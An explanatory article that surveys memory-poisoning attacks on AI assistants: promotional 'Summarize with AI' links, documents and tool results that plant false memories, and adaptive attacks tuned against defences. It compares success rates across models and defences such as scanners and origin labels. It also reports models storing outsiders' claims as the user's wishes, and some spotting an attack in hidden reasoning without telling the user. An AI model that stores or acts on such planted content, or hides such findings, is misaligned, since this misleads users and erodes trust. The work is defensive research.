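An AI assistant with a memory stores sentences about its user, for example about her profession or the sources she likes. A third party who can plant a sentence there can state the desired conclusion directly, without working out which videos or searches would lead a service to infer it.

Most major assistants accept links that open the assistant with a prompt already in the user's input box. People can use these links to share questions, but a company can also put one behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its site, with a prompt that asks for more than a summary. Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. Besides asking for a summary, each prompt told the assistant to remember the company, usually as a trusted source.

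All 31 companies were real businesses rather than scammers. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were meant to store whole passages of advertising copy. Another prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site.

Microsoft's article gives the number of prompts as 50 in one place and "over 50" in another, a minor difference. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) departs further from the article by saying that over 50 companies, rather than prompts, were involved.

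Reflectiz, a company that monitors websites for security problems, later reported finding more of these buttons. One was on the blog of a business that sells software for managing users' consent. Another vendor put them on pages comparing its security product with competitors', where readers might expect a neutral second opinion. Reflectiz gives no total, so its report confirms that the practice continued but doesn't show whether it grew. Reflectiz also sells a service that detects such links.

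### From a link to a changed answer

A company benefits from one of these links only if someone clicks it, the assistant stores the memory, and the memory changes a later answer. Microsoft counted the distinct prompts in the links, not the clicks, stored memories or purchases, so the count could be the same whether a few people or millions received them. The count is probably too low in one respect, because it leaves out buttons whose links nobody emailed during those 60 days.

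Microsoft has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells the security software that the article recommends for finding the links. The article's most alarming story, in which a company signs a multi-year contract on a manipulated assistant's advice, is fictional. In a demonstration with an invented website, an assistant did list the site as a trusted source after a click, but one demonstration doesn't show how often this happens. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

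Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured how a memory affects which sources an assistant cites. He asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using the same ten search results for every trial of a question. In some trials, the model also received a one-sentence memory saying that the user liked to read a certain publisher. That publisher then appeared among the first three sources in the answer 33 to 39 percentage points more often. GPT-6 Astra cited the right-leaning publisher named in the memory among its first three sources in 78% of answers, up from 24%. A memory about a houseplant on the user's desk had no detectable effect.

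These figures may overstate the effect of a planted memory in practice. Hagar inserted each memory himself, immediately before the question and with no others around it. He also used open-source software instead of a commercial assistant, which might store the planted sentence among hundreds of others and never retrieve it. His memories stated a preference, while the promotional prompts mostly describe a company as reliable, which could have a weaker or stronger effect.

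A third party could also do harm by planting a false description of the user that names no source. In another of Hagar's tests, the memory described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and developing a theory about problems with the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, compared with 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A citation puts the article in front of the user even if the model doesn't endorse the claim.

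Whether the buttons are worth using depends largely on how often assistants store these requests. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant who advises food bloggers, reports how often readers clicked two buttons on a well-known food blog. They clicked the button for summarising a recipe 745 times and the one for substituting ingredients 5,416 times. Suppose that 745 different readers click a button that also asks the assistant to remember the site, and that each later asks ten questions for which the assistant might cite it. Using Hagar's lower figure of 33 points, the site would gain about 490 prominent citations if assistants stored 20% of the requests, but only about 25 if they stored 1%.

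Markee says there is no evidence that the buttons directly improve search rankings or lead assistants to cite a site more often at scale. The blog's visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, but he doesn't separate the effect of the buttons from the general growth in ChatGPT use.

### Someone else's words in the user's input box

An assistant that stores one of these requests has wrongly attributed a company's words to the user. The mistake is understandable, because developers teach assistants to follow instructions from the user and distrust those in web pages and documents. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, under which the assistant may save a memory only if the user's typed query asks for it. The assistant must ignore a request in an uploaded file, even one phrased as if the user had typed it. A prompt from a link would probably get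 past this rule, because it appears where the assistant expects the user's typing.

Assuming that the user wrote whatever is in the input box is reasonable for most requests, but it may be badly wrong for requests to remember a company as a trusted source. Suppose an assistant receives 400 of these in a month, 100 written by users and 300 from links. The chance that a third party wrote any given one is 75%. An assistant that trusts everything in the box treats that chance as zero, just as the household robot did when it assumed that the owner had put out the pans.

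The forged searches of 2013 caused a similar error. Google correctly identified the account and the browser, but the person using them hadn't searched for anything. With the buttons, the user does click, which makes the error harder to spot. Her click is good evidence that she wants a summary, but almost no evidence about whether she trusts the company, because the button didn't offer a summary without the extra request. The assistant is wrong about the options she had, like the robot that thought the shopper had considered both packets of peanuts.

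Markee argues that security researchers overstate the problem. He agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, but says a visible prompt that the user chooses to run is like a bookmark. The comparison is fair for a button labelled "Remember this site", since a user who clicks it probably wants the assistant to remember the site. It is less convincing for the example he recommends, which asks for a summary of a fish recipe and also tells the assistant to associate the blog with expertise in such recipes. A reader may want the recipe without having any opinion about the blog's expertise.

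Whether the user sees the prompt before it runs also matters. Markee says that users can edit or ignore it, while Reflectiz says that it runs immediately, without a warning. Microsoft says that the text appears in the input box but also that it runs automatically. These accounts may differ because assistants handle the prompt differently. If the user has to send the prompt herself, doing so is some evidence that she agrees with it, though people who expect a summary may not read to the end. If it runs immediately, she has no chance to object.

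### Installing a button and checking a memory

This technique costs the third party very little. AInauten's *AI Summary Widget* gives website owners a ready-made prompt called "Cite & Remember", which asks the assistant to treat their content as authoritative. A similar tool of the same name is free and requires no account, and the owner only has to paste some code into the site. The main risk for a legitimate business is probably embarrassment if someone reads the link.

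Users have to do much more to guard against these buttons than website owners do to install them. Microsoft advises users to check where links lead before clicking, look through their assistant's memories regularly, and delete any they don't remember creating. In Copilot, the list of memories is several menus deep in the settings. Hagar notes that people often don't edit these memories and are often unaware of how much an assistant has stored about them. If a website owner takes ten minutes to install a button and 1,000 users each spend five minutes a month checking for its effects, the users together spend about 83 hours a month, and most of them will find nothing.

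Even a careful user may miss a planted memory. A note that a certain health site is reliable looks like something she could have asked the assistant to remember months ago, and she may have forgotten the click that created it. She could judge the note much more easily if the assistant had also stored where it came from. Microsoft also suggests clearing the memory from time to time, which removes planted notes even if the user hasn't recognised them. But this also deletes the notes she wanted, so she has to tell the assistant again that she is vegetarian or prefers short answers.

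Companies can do some of the checking for their staff. Microsoft recommends searching emails and chat messages for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". This takes little effort, but a marketer who knows the list can choose other words, and the search also flags harmless links, such as a button clearly labelled as saving a recipe to the assistant's memory.

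The assistant's developer is in a better position to act, because the service can detect that a prompt arrived in a link. The service could run the summary as usual and ask before storing anything: "This link contains an instruction to remember this company as a trusted source. Should I?" People who type their own requests would never see the question. Those who click a button openly labelled "Remember this site" would have to spend a few seconds confirming their request. The question would protect users less if they saw it so often that they began to say yes without reading it.

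## Documents that plant false memories about the user

A web page, email or shared file can cause an assistant to store a *planted memory*, a false statement about the user that remains after the document is gone. This can happen even though the assistant usually has some sign that the user didn't write the document. By contrast, a promotional link puts a company's words in the input box, where the assistant expects the user's own.

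### How an assistant remembers

Assistants with a memory work in three stages. A *writer* decides what to store from a conversation. In a later conversation, a *retriever* selects the memories that may matter for the new request, and the language model uses them in its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues write this as

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}), \qquad y = G\big(U',\, R(U', \mathcal{M}')\big)$$

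Here $U$ is what the user submits, including any document she shares, and the writer $W$ adds to the existing memories $\mathcal{M}$. Later, the retriever $R$ picks memories relevant to a new request $U'$, and the model $G$ produces the answer $y$. The document is in $U$ but not in $U'$, so the model can no longer check a memory against the text it came from.

In assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that talks to the user also writes the memories, by calling a tool. Other systems use a separate *memory manager*, a second language model that reads the exchange afterwards and extracts statements worth keeping. Some retrievers give the model every memory, some pick the memories closest in meaning to the request, and some use another language model to choose.

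A planted memory changes an answer only if the memory system stores it and later retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. The assistant doesn't reliably know who supplied the statement at any of these stages. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that current systems have no robust way to track where a memory came from, and that agents treat what they retrieve as trusted knowledge.

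### How often a document plants a memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, computer code and emails. A simulated user asked an ordinary question about each document. In 500 pairs, the false memory described the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as a favourite brand, a political view or an illness. In the other 200, it described how the user wanted tasks done, such as by sending finished files to a certain web address.

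The researchers added text to each document to make the assistant store the false memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the stored statement kept the intended meaning. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | About the user, model writes | About the user, separate manager | About tasks, model writes | About tasks, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
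| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

When the researchers tried an older attack, which puts the false memory in an invented customer review, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude stored it at most 4.2% of the time. Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored it in 62% to 79% of cases. The much higher rates in the table came from text produced by an automated search that kept revising the wording after failures. A developer who had tested GPT-5.5 only against the invented review would have thought it nearly immune.

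Documents plant false memories less often when a separate manager handles memory, because the manager receives only the user's question and the assistant's answer. The false statement has to get from the document into the answer, and the manager then has to save it. The source of a claim is also harder to trace, since a claim from a stranger's file reaches the manager in the assistant's own words.

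Some memory managers store false memories far more often than others. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same conversations to five small models acting as managers, the most cautious stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and the least cautious in 63.8%. The cautious models often stored nothing in borderline cases, so they may also miss things that honest users want kept, which this comparison didn't measure.

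When an attack fails, the user may never learn that anyone tried. When the model wrote its own memory and stored nothing about the user, Claude openly rejected the request or called the content untrustworthy 41.9% of the time. The other five models each did so at most 4.1% of the time, and mostly just answered the question. GPT-5.5 and Kimi sometimes identified the attack in their hidden reasoning without mentioning it to the user. A warning would let the user know that the document is suspect before she gives it to a colleague or another assistant. When Claude did store a false memory, it typically began its answer by saying it had saved a memory, which at least gives an attentive user a chance to object.

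### Live products and the software around the model

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on public websites. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi-K2.6. They used only attacks that had already worked in simulation. The tests therefore show that simulated successes carry over to real products, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed, so Claude's result is compatible with its much lower rates in the table.

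Pulipaka and colleagues simulated each company's software, partly from leaked copies of the *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. When they swapped these set-ups between models, GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in the GPT-style set-up but fewer in those modelled on Claude and Gemini. The GPT-style software passes a document to the model as plain text, while Claude's wraps it in tags that give its name and type. The tags may help a model tell the document from the user's words. The swap also changed the storage tool and the instructions about memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

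In more permissive set-ups, Claude still resisted most of the false memories about tasks, which suggests that its training also contributes. But the results for GPT-5.5 mean that storage rates depend on the software as well as the model, so a company that puts the same model into its own product can't assume it will get the same protection.

### From a stored sentence to a changed answer

To test whether planted memories had any effect, the researchers placed 400 of them among honest ones and started new conversations without the original documents. In half of these conversations, the user's requests were related to the false memory. When another language model retrieved memories, it selected false memories about the user in 90% to 95% of the related conversations and 3% to 8% of the unrelated ones. It selected false memories about tasks in 94% to 98% of the related conversations and 13%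 to 18% of the unrelated ones.

A retriever that always returns a fixed number of memories is less selective. One that returned the 15 closest in meaning, out of 40 to 60 stored, brought up false memories about the user in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations. Returning only five reduced this to 3% to 6%, but the retriever still brought up the false memory in at least 90% of related conversations. A limit of five would also leave out any genuine memory that ranked sixth or lower.

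Once a false memory about the user was in a model's context, it influenced 42% of related conversations with GPT-5.4 and 85% with DeepSeek. It influenced at most 6% of unrelated conversations with any model. A language model judged whether the memory had influenced each conversation, and its ratings agreed substantially with people's.

The three stages can offset each other. GPT-5.4 stores nearly every planted memory but often doesn't use it, whereas Claude stores fewer and uses them more. Multiplying the rates for related conversations gives

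$$0.994 \times 0.94 \times 0.42 \approx 0.39 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.642 \times 0.91 \times 0.69 \approx 0.40$$

for GPT-5.4 and Claude respectively. Judged by storage alone, Claude looks much safer, but a user who asks a related question is about equally likely to get a changed answer from either. The paper's own end-to-end rates for false memories about the user run from 41.0% to 73.9% in related conversations and reach at most 1.0% in unrelated ones. For false memories about tasks, they run from 3.0% to 66.0% in related conversations.

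### Why a false preference is hard to notice

A planted memory has the most effect when it seems useful. Suppose a user asks which drinks to buy for a party, and the assistant has a planted memory that she prefers a certain brand. Recommending that brand answers her question and appears to personalise the answer, which is the purpose of the memory feature. She may not know that a memory was involved.

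Invented personal details can be even harder to spot because they can make the assistant leave things out. If a memory wrongly says that the user has diabetes, the assistant may not suggest some recipes, and she can't tell what is missing. On average across the six models, with related and unrelated conversations combined, invented personal details influenced 40.0% of answers, invented brand preferences influenced 41.5%, and invented political beliefs influenced 28.0%.

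The model, too, has little evidence that such a memory is false. The sentence "the user prefers this brand" reads the same whether it came from the user or a marketing page, and it is plausible because many people do prefer that brand. The neighbour who perfectly copied Alice's habits exploited the same limit. The model could compare the memory with what else it knows about Alice, but a third party can choose a topic on which she has never expressed an opinion.

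### Defences against fixed and adaptive attackers

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change what the model reads. The first adds plain instructions not to form memories from outside content. The second uses instructions that a program repeatedly rewrote in response to successful attacks. The third marks every document as untrusted and adds a reminder, and the fourth combines the marks with the plain instructions.

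They tested each defence against the original attack and against an adaptive attacker, who redesigned the text with the defence in place. The table shows how often, in per cent, a model that writes its own memory stored a false statement about the user. The figure for the original attack comes first, followed by the figure for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Plain instructions | Optimised instructions | Marked documents | Marks and plain instructions |
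|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

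Optimised instructions cut the storage rate for false memories to near zero on five of the six models under the original attack. The adaptive attacker then raised it from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi. For DeepSeek under the adaptive attack, the paper gives 25.2% in its table and 21.8% in its text, but either figure is a sharp increase.

Testing only against the original attack could lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. For GPT-5.5, optimised instructions look slightly better than marks with plain instructions in that test, at 1.2% against 1.8%, but under the adaptive attack they let through almost six times as many false memories as marks with plain instructions. No defence was best for every model. Marking documents protected Kimi well but did little for DeepSeek.

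The adaptive figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. In several cases the redesigned text did worse than the original, so the search hadn't found the best attack. Even when the rate per document is low, the risk can grow as a user opens more documents. If each hostile document had an independent 2.6% chance of planting a memory, someone who opened twenty would have a 41% chance of at least one false memory being planted. The chances may not be independent, though, because a model that resists a certain wording once may resist it every time.

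The instructions seem to cause few problems for honest users in the cases the researchers measured. With either plain or optimised instructions, all the models still stored a high proportion of what users directly asked them to remember, and what they stored matched the request. A harder case is a user who shares her CV and expects the assistant to learn her profession from it. Instructions never to form memories from documents would probably prevent that unless she also explicitly asked the assistant to remember it.

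Scanning documents before the assistant reads them might prevent this problem. The best scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tested was a language model that finds the hostile passage and removes it. It scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the passage. They also trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity. With as few as 125 training documents, these detectors ranked an attacked document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. However, the detectors require access to the model's internals, which companies that build on someone else's service usually don't have.

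### False statements that contain no command

Scanners work best when a hostile passage tells the assistant to remember something. Dash and colleagues distinguish such passages, which contain recognisable signals, from text that states something false in a form the assistant is likely to save. For instance, a policy document might describe an invented company rule, or a report might claim that a task went well when done a certain way.

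The researchers tested four existing defences against prompt injection on passages with signals and passages without them. The most accurate, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, detected 84.4% of the passages with signals but only 42.5% of those without. PIGuard, a smaller detector, detected 51.7% and 18.3%. After the researchers retrained PIGuard on planted memories, it detected about 47% of the passages without signals, but its detection rate for those with signals fell to 48%.

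False alarms can make a detector useless, and one of the four, DataFilter, flagged 53.3% of harmless inputs. PromptArmor flagged only 1%, but even that could be a nuisance if attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand were hostile, only about one alarm in sixteen would be genuine at PromptArmor's overall detection rate of 67.7%, and users might start to ignore the alarms.

Assistants can also check each memory just before storing it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models with 1,227 cases covering false facts, preferences, instructions and task records. Some attacks put the whole falsehood in one record, while others split it into records that look harmless separately. For example, an assistant might store that the user orders drinks for her office, that the office has changed supplier, and that the new supplier is a certain company. The remaining attacks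 take effect only in a particular situation, such as at the end of the month.

The table shows how often the attacks changed later behaviour and how often the models answered correctly without an attack, both as percentages.

| Defence | Whole falsehood | Split falsehood | Dormant falsehood | Right answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
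| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |
| Filter for improbable text | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 61.3 |

Checking records one at a time can't detect harm that arises only when several records are combined or when a later situation triggers one. The combined defence also adjusts what the assistant retrieves, which helps against falsehoods split across several records because they work only if all the pieces are retrieved together. The improbable-text filter deprived honest users of a third of the right answers and stopped very few attacks, although a version the researchers adapted to the task did much better.

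Gao and colleagues also removed the records responsible for a wrong answer and reran the request, which corrected the answer in 89% to 96% of cases. Deleting a planted memory therefore usually works, but when a falsehood is split across several records, the user has to find and delete records that each look innocent.

### More ways into memory

Documents that induce an assistant to call its storage tool are only one way to plant a memory. Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write memories, an *agent* being an assistant that carries out tasks with tools:

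- An explicit instruction tells the agent to store something.
- A standing policy tells the agent to keep whatever seems relevant.
- The agent summarises a long conversation to free up space and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a saved procedure for future use.

Nine weaknesses leave these channels open. Two are in the models, which don't reliably separate instructions from data and lose track of who said what when sources mix. Two are in developers' prompts, which contain vague storage policies and requests for summaries that don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the system's design. Text from all sources shares one context, and the agent stores both memories and procedures without any check. Outsiders can influence when the agent summarises, because longer text fills the available space sooner. Agents that refine their saved procedures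 treat each run without errors as proof that every step belongs there, including any step that an outsider added.

When an agent writes these summaries, it can make the same mistake as the robot that counted five pans as five separate pieces of evidence. An outsider can repeat a claim in different words across several sources, and the agent takes the repetition as a sign of importance. In tests, this got false content into memory 45.1% of the time on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and 85.2% of the time on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. An agent that checked whether the sources were independent would give the repetition less weight, but it would need to know where each source came from.

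OpenClaw stored the false content 34.3% of the time and HERMES 66.7%, averaged over all types of attack. When the content was in memory, it influenced a related later session 17.4% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.7% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an estimated 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES that would both store the content and influence a related later session.

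Both agents ran the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap isn't due to the model. HERMES stores more freely and loads its memory into the model's context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model searches for them. Dash and colleagues point out that the more permissive settings also make an agent more useful on long tasks, so an owner who chooses the cautious design loses some of the benefit of memory. They tested only one model, and the rates for others could be quite different. In some tests, such as those with emails and web pages, they pasted in the hostile content and labeled it untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would fetch it with a tool.

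### One false memory over many sessions

Most of these tests cover only a single later conversation, but a real memory can last for months and change as the assistant adds to it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content through sequences of up to 60 sessions. An agent did office work, planned travel, handled a bank account or managed messages. A tool returned hostile text once, normally in the first session, and the attacker did nothing after that. One example is an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address.

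The researchers compared five open-source memory systems, all running the same model. They tested plain hostile text and hostile text they had improved through trial runs on each system. The table covers sequences whose tasks all came from the same kind of work. It shows the percentage of sequences in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in a later session, then the percentage of all later tasks in which it did.

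| Memory system | Sequences affected, plain | Sequences affected, improved | Later tasks affected, plain | Later tasks affected, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7 | 71.0 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 24.7 | 30.1 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 16.7 | 50.5 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 39.8 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 38.7 | 66.7 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Storage explains little of the variation, because four of the systems kept some form of the plain text in nearly every run. Graphiti stores whole episodes but returns only short facts about how things are related, and in one banking run these facts omitted the hostile part. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything and lost the plain text altogether in 39% of runs. Letta always keeps some memories in view, and its rate hardly fell even after more than 30 sessions.

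A planted memory can also create evidence for itself. If the agent acts on it, a record of that action also enters memory, and a later session may retrieve both. On average across the five systems, 28% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved at least one such later record with the plain text, and 50% did with the improved text. The agent then appears to have both a stated preference from the user and a history of acting on it, although both come from one email. A user who deletes the original memory may leave the later records in place.

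A long history of ordinary conversations weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 such conversations, roughly 500 messages, and then ran sequences that mixed all four kinds of work. All five systems retrieved the hostile content less often than in the same sequences without this history, and the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. On Letta, retrieval dropped from 55.7% of later sessions to 7.9%, and the agent never did what the attacker wanted. On Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45.2% of sequences. New users are probably the most exposed, much as new accounts were in the attacks on YouTube recommendations.

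The attack can also make the agent less accurate about the user's real history, even if the agent never does what the attacker wanted. After the sequences with a long history, the agent answered a question about the earlier conversations, and the planted content made its answers less accurate on A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0.

### What the attacker can reach

The success rates in these studies differ partly because the researchers gave their attackers different access. *MemPoison* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), which is unrelated to the paper of the same title by Gao and colleagues, reports rates of up to 95%. The attacker can talk to an assistant whose memory several people share, and can practise on a local copy of the kind of model that retrievers use to compare meanings. The attacker uses this access to design content that survives being rewritten for storage in memory and is retrieved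 only when a chosen phrase appears.

Teams already share AI assistants in workplace chat. A message from one colleague, or from someone who has taken over a colleague's account, can change what the assistant later tells everyone else. Even if the assistant attributes the message to the right account, it may be wrong to treat one member's claim as what the whole team wants.

| Study | What the attacker can do | What counts as success | Success rate without a defence |
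|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Supply one document | A false memory about the user changes a related later answer | 41.0% to 73.9% |
| Dash and colleagues | Supply outside content | The agent stores the content and later acts on it | About 5% and 43% |
| Gao and colleagues | Send content as a user, a tool or another agent | A later answer matches the attacker's aim | 54.7% to 66.9% |
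| Yang and colleagues | Alter one tool result | The agent serves the attacker in at least one later task | 14.5% to 45.7% |
| Yang and colleagues, improved text | Also know the memory system and make trial runs | The same | 30.1% to 71.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Talk to the assistant or supply outside content, and practise on a similar retrieval model | A chosen phrase brings up the false content and changes the answer | Up to 95% |

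These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models, tasks and definitions of success also differ. Comparisons within a single study better show how much access helps an attacker. In *MemoryDojo*, the hostile text arrived by the same route in both versions of the attack, but knowing the memory system and having a chance to practise tripled the share of affected sequences on Letta. On Kimi, designing the text around the optimised instructions increased the storage rate tenfold.

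In tests by Gao and colleagues, false content from a tool or another agent changed later behaviour more often than false content that came through the user's own messages. A third party who can only publish a web page or send an email may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect from their indirect access. A single page can also reach many assistants.

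## Assistants that record where their evidence came from

A planted memory works because the assistant uses it without any record that it came from a document. An assistant can avoid this by storing an *origin record* with each piece of evidence, a label that names who or what supplied it, and by limiting what evidence from each source may change. This defence doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, which helps because some misleading text looks ordinary.

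### Misleading code without instructions

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to write a function, the assistant also reads other parts of the project, many of them written by other people, and combines everything into one prompt. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) surveyed seven coding assistants. All of them collected code automatically, and none let programmers see, limit or log what it collected.

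The researchers studied an attacker who contributes to the same project and changes only names, such as a variable's. The program works as before, but when a colleague later asks the assistant for new code, it reads the renamed code and may write something worse. In one test, renaming a single variable led GitHub Copilot to write a database search that outsiders could exploit, although it had previously written a safe one. The researchers reported this case, and it no longer seems to work.

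The attacker finds harmful names by trying many of them on a copy of the victim's set-up. Across eight models, including GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, this search turned an average of 84% of correct answers to ordinary programming exercises into wrong ones. In a security test, it got a model to write working code with a security hole 52% of the time. These rates measure how often a search finds a harmful name, and most name changes do no harm. The search took 20 to 501 queries on average for ordinary bugs and about 2,900 to 5,900 for security holes. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

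A filter that deletes instructions would not help here, because the attack contains none. Checking the assistant's output is also difficult, because the security holes in the researchers' case studies came from omitting a safety check, which looks less suspicious than adding harmful code. Replacing all descriptive names before the model reads the code might stop the attack, but models rely on those names, so honest programmers would get worse code.

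Polite emails can get past a filter, as false statements without commands did in Dash and colleagues' tests. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), PromptArmor flagged 85% of false messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as friendly news, such as an email introducing an outsider as a new colleague who would like copies of client emails.

Štorek and colleagues attribute the coding failures to models treating equivalent code inconsistently, so the models may not have had a false belief about what the programmer wants. But the assistants had no way to give a stranger's code less influence than the programmer's own. The researchers suggest processing each source separately. That would require knowing how much each source influenced the output, which current models can't reliably provide. A cruder method doesn't need this information because it assumes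 that everything a model reads influences everything it then writes.

### How a label travels

Computer security researchers call this method *information-flow control*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to AI agents. One kind of label they describe is the set of everyone who could have written a piece of data. If a model produces text $y$ from inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the label of the text is

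$$L(y) = L(x_1) \cup L(x_2) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n)$$

A summary of two emails, one from Ann and one from Ben, gets the label {Ann, Ben}, even if the model used only Ann's. Software outside the model works out the label, so no wording in either email can change it.

Costa and colleagues use labels to control actions, but the same method could protect a profile of the user's preferences. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare soft drinks, and a web page it reads might contain the claim that the user prefers Brand X.

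1. The browsing tool fetches the page, and the software labels its text with the page's address. It labels the request she typed "user".
2. The model summarises the page in reply to her request. The summary gets the label {user, page}, since either could have contributed to any sentence in it.
3. The model proposes adding "prefers Brand X" to her profile. The profile accepts only statements with the label {user}, so the software refuses. It stores "this page claims that the user prefers Brand X" in a separate list instead.
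4. A month later, she asks for drinks for a party. If the assistant retrieves the claim, the label comes with it. The assistant may use the claim to tell her what the page said, but not to choose a brand.
5. If the claim matters enough, the assistant asks her about it. If she confirms it, the software creates a new record with the label {user} and a link to the page. If she denies it, the software marks the claim as false.

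The software has to check the label in step 4 as well as in step 3. Otherwise the assistant could correctly store the statement as a claim but later treat it as a fact.

Labels also make it easier to remove a false belief. If the later records in the *MemoryDojo* tests had inherited the label of the original email, the user could have found and deleted them all together.

However, the labels can spread too far. Suppose the user mentions, after the assistant has opened the page, that she is vegetarian. A memory writer that reads the whole conversation would label this statement {user, page}, so her profile would exclude something she said herself. A memory writer that reads only her messages would avoid this, but it couldn't interpret a reply such as "yes, the second one" without the options the assistant had offered.

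### Asking the user to confirm

The question in step 5 should say where the claim came from: "A page you opened in May says you prefer Brand X. Is that right?" Otherwise she might assume she had mentioned the brand herself. The software should also write the question from a fixed template, so that whoever wrote the page can't choose the wording.

The assistant can save her time by waiting to ask about a claim until it matters. Suppose she opens 30 pages a month that each make a claim about her, and only two of those claims are ever relevant to something she asks for. Waiting reduces the number of questions from 30 to two. However, she then has to answer while she is busy with something else, perhaps long after she has forgotten the page.

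A page's owner can still gain from the question. If 10,000 visitors are asked about Brand X and 2% say yes without reading, the owner has planted 200 false preferences. Costa and colleagues warn that requests for approval also give attackers a chance to manipulate people. As with Alice's apples, the assistant should weigh the drawbacks of asking against the harm from a mistake. It can ignore a page's claim about soft drinks, but it should probably ask about a letter that mentions a nut allergy.

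### What labels protect and what users lose

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that checks labels before an agent takes a consequential action, such as sending money. A simple version of this check soon blocks almost everything, because one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

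Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarize her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model passes the variable containing the emails to an isolated model that has no tools. The isolated model writes the summary and puts it in another variable, which the planning model sends without reading the contents. A hostile email can spoil the summary but can't change who receives it.

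The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. The table gives results for GPT-4o. The completion rates were measured without attacks and averaged over the four kinds of software.

| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 84% |
| Labels checked, no variables | 0 | 42% |
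| Variables used, labels not checked | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with both | 0 | 50% |

FIDES stopped every attack and completed more tasks than the simple check, but it still failed about 40% of the tasks that the unprotected agent could do. Many of these failures were intended. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, FIDES blocks the payment because the file's text would determine it. This protects users from forged bills but also stops them from paying real ones this way. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

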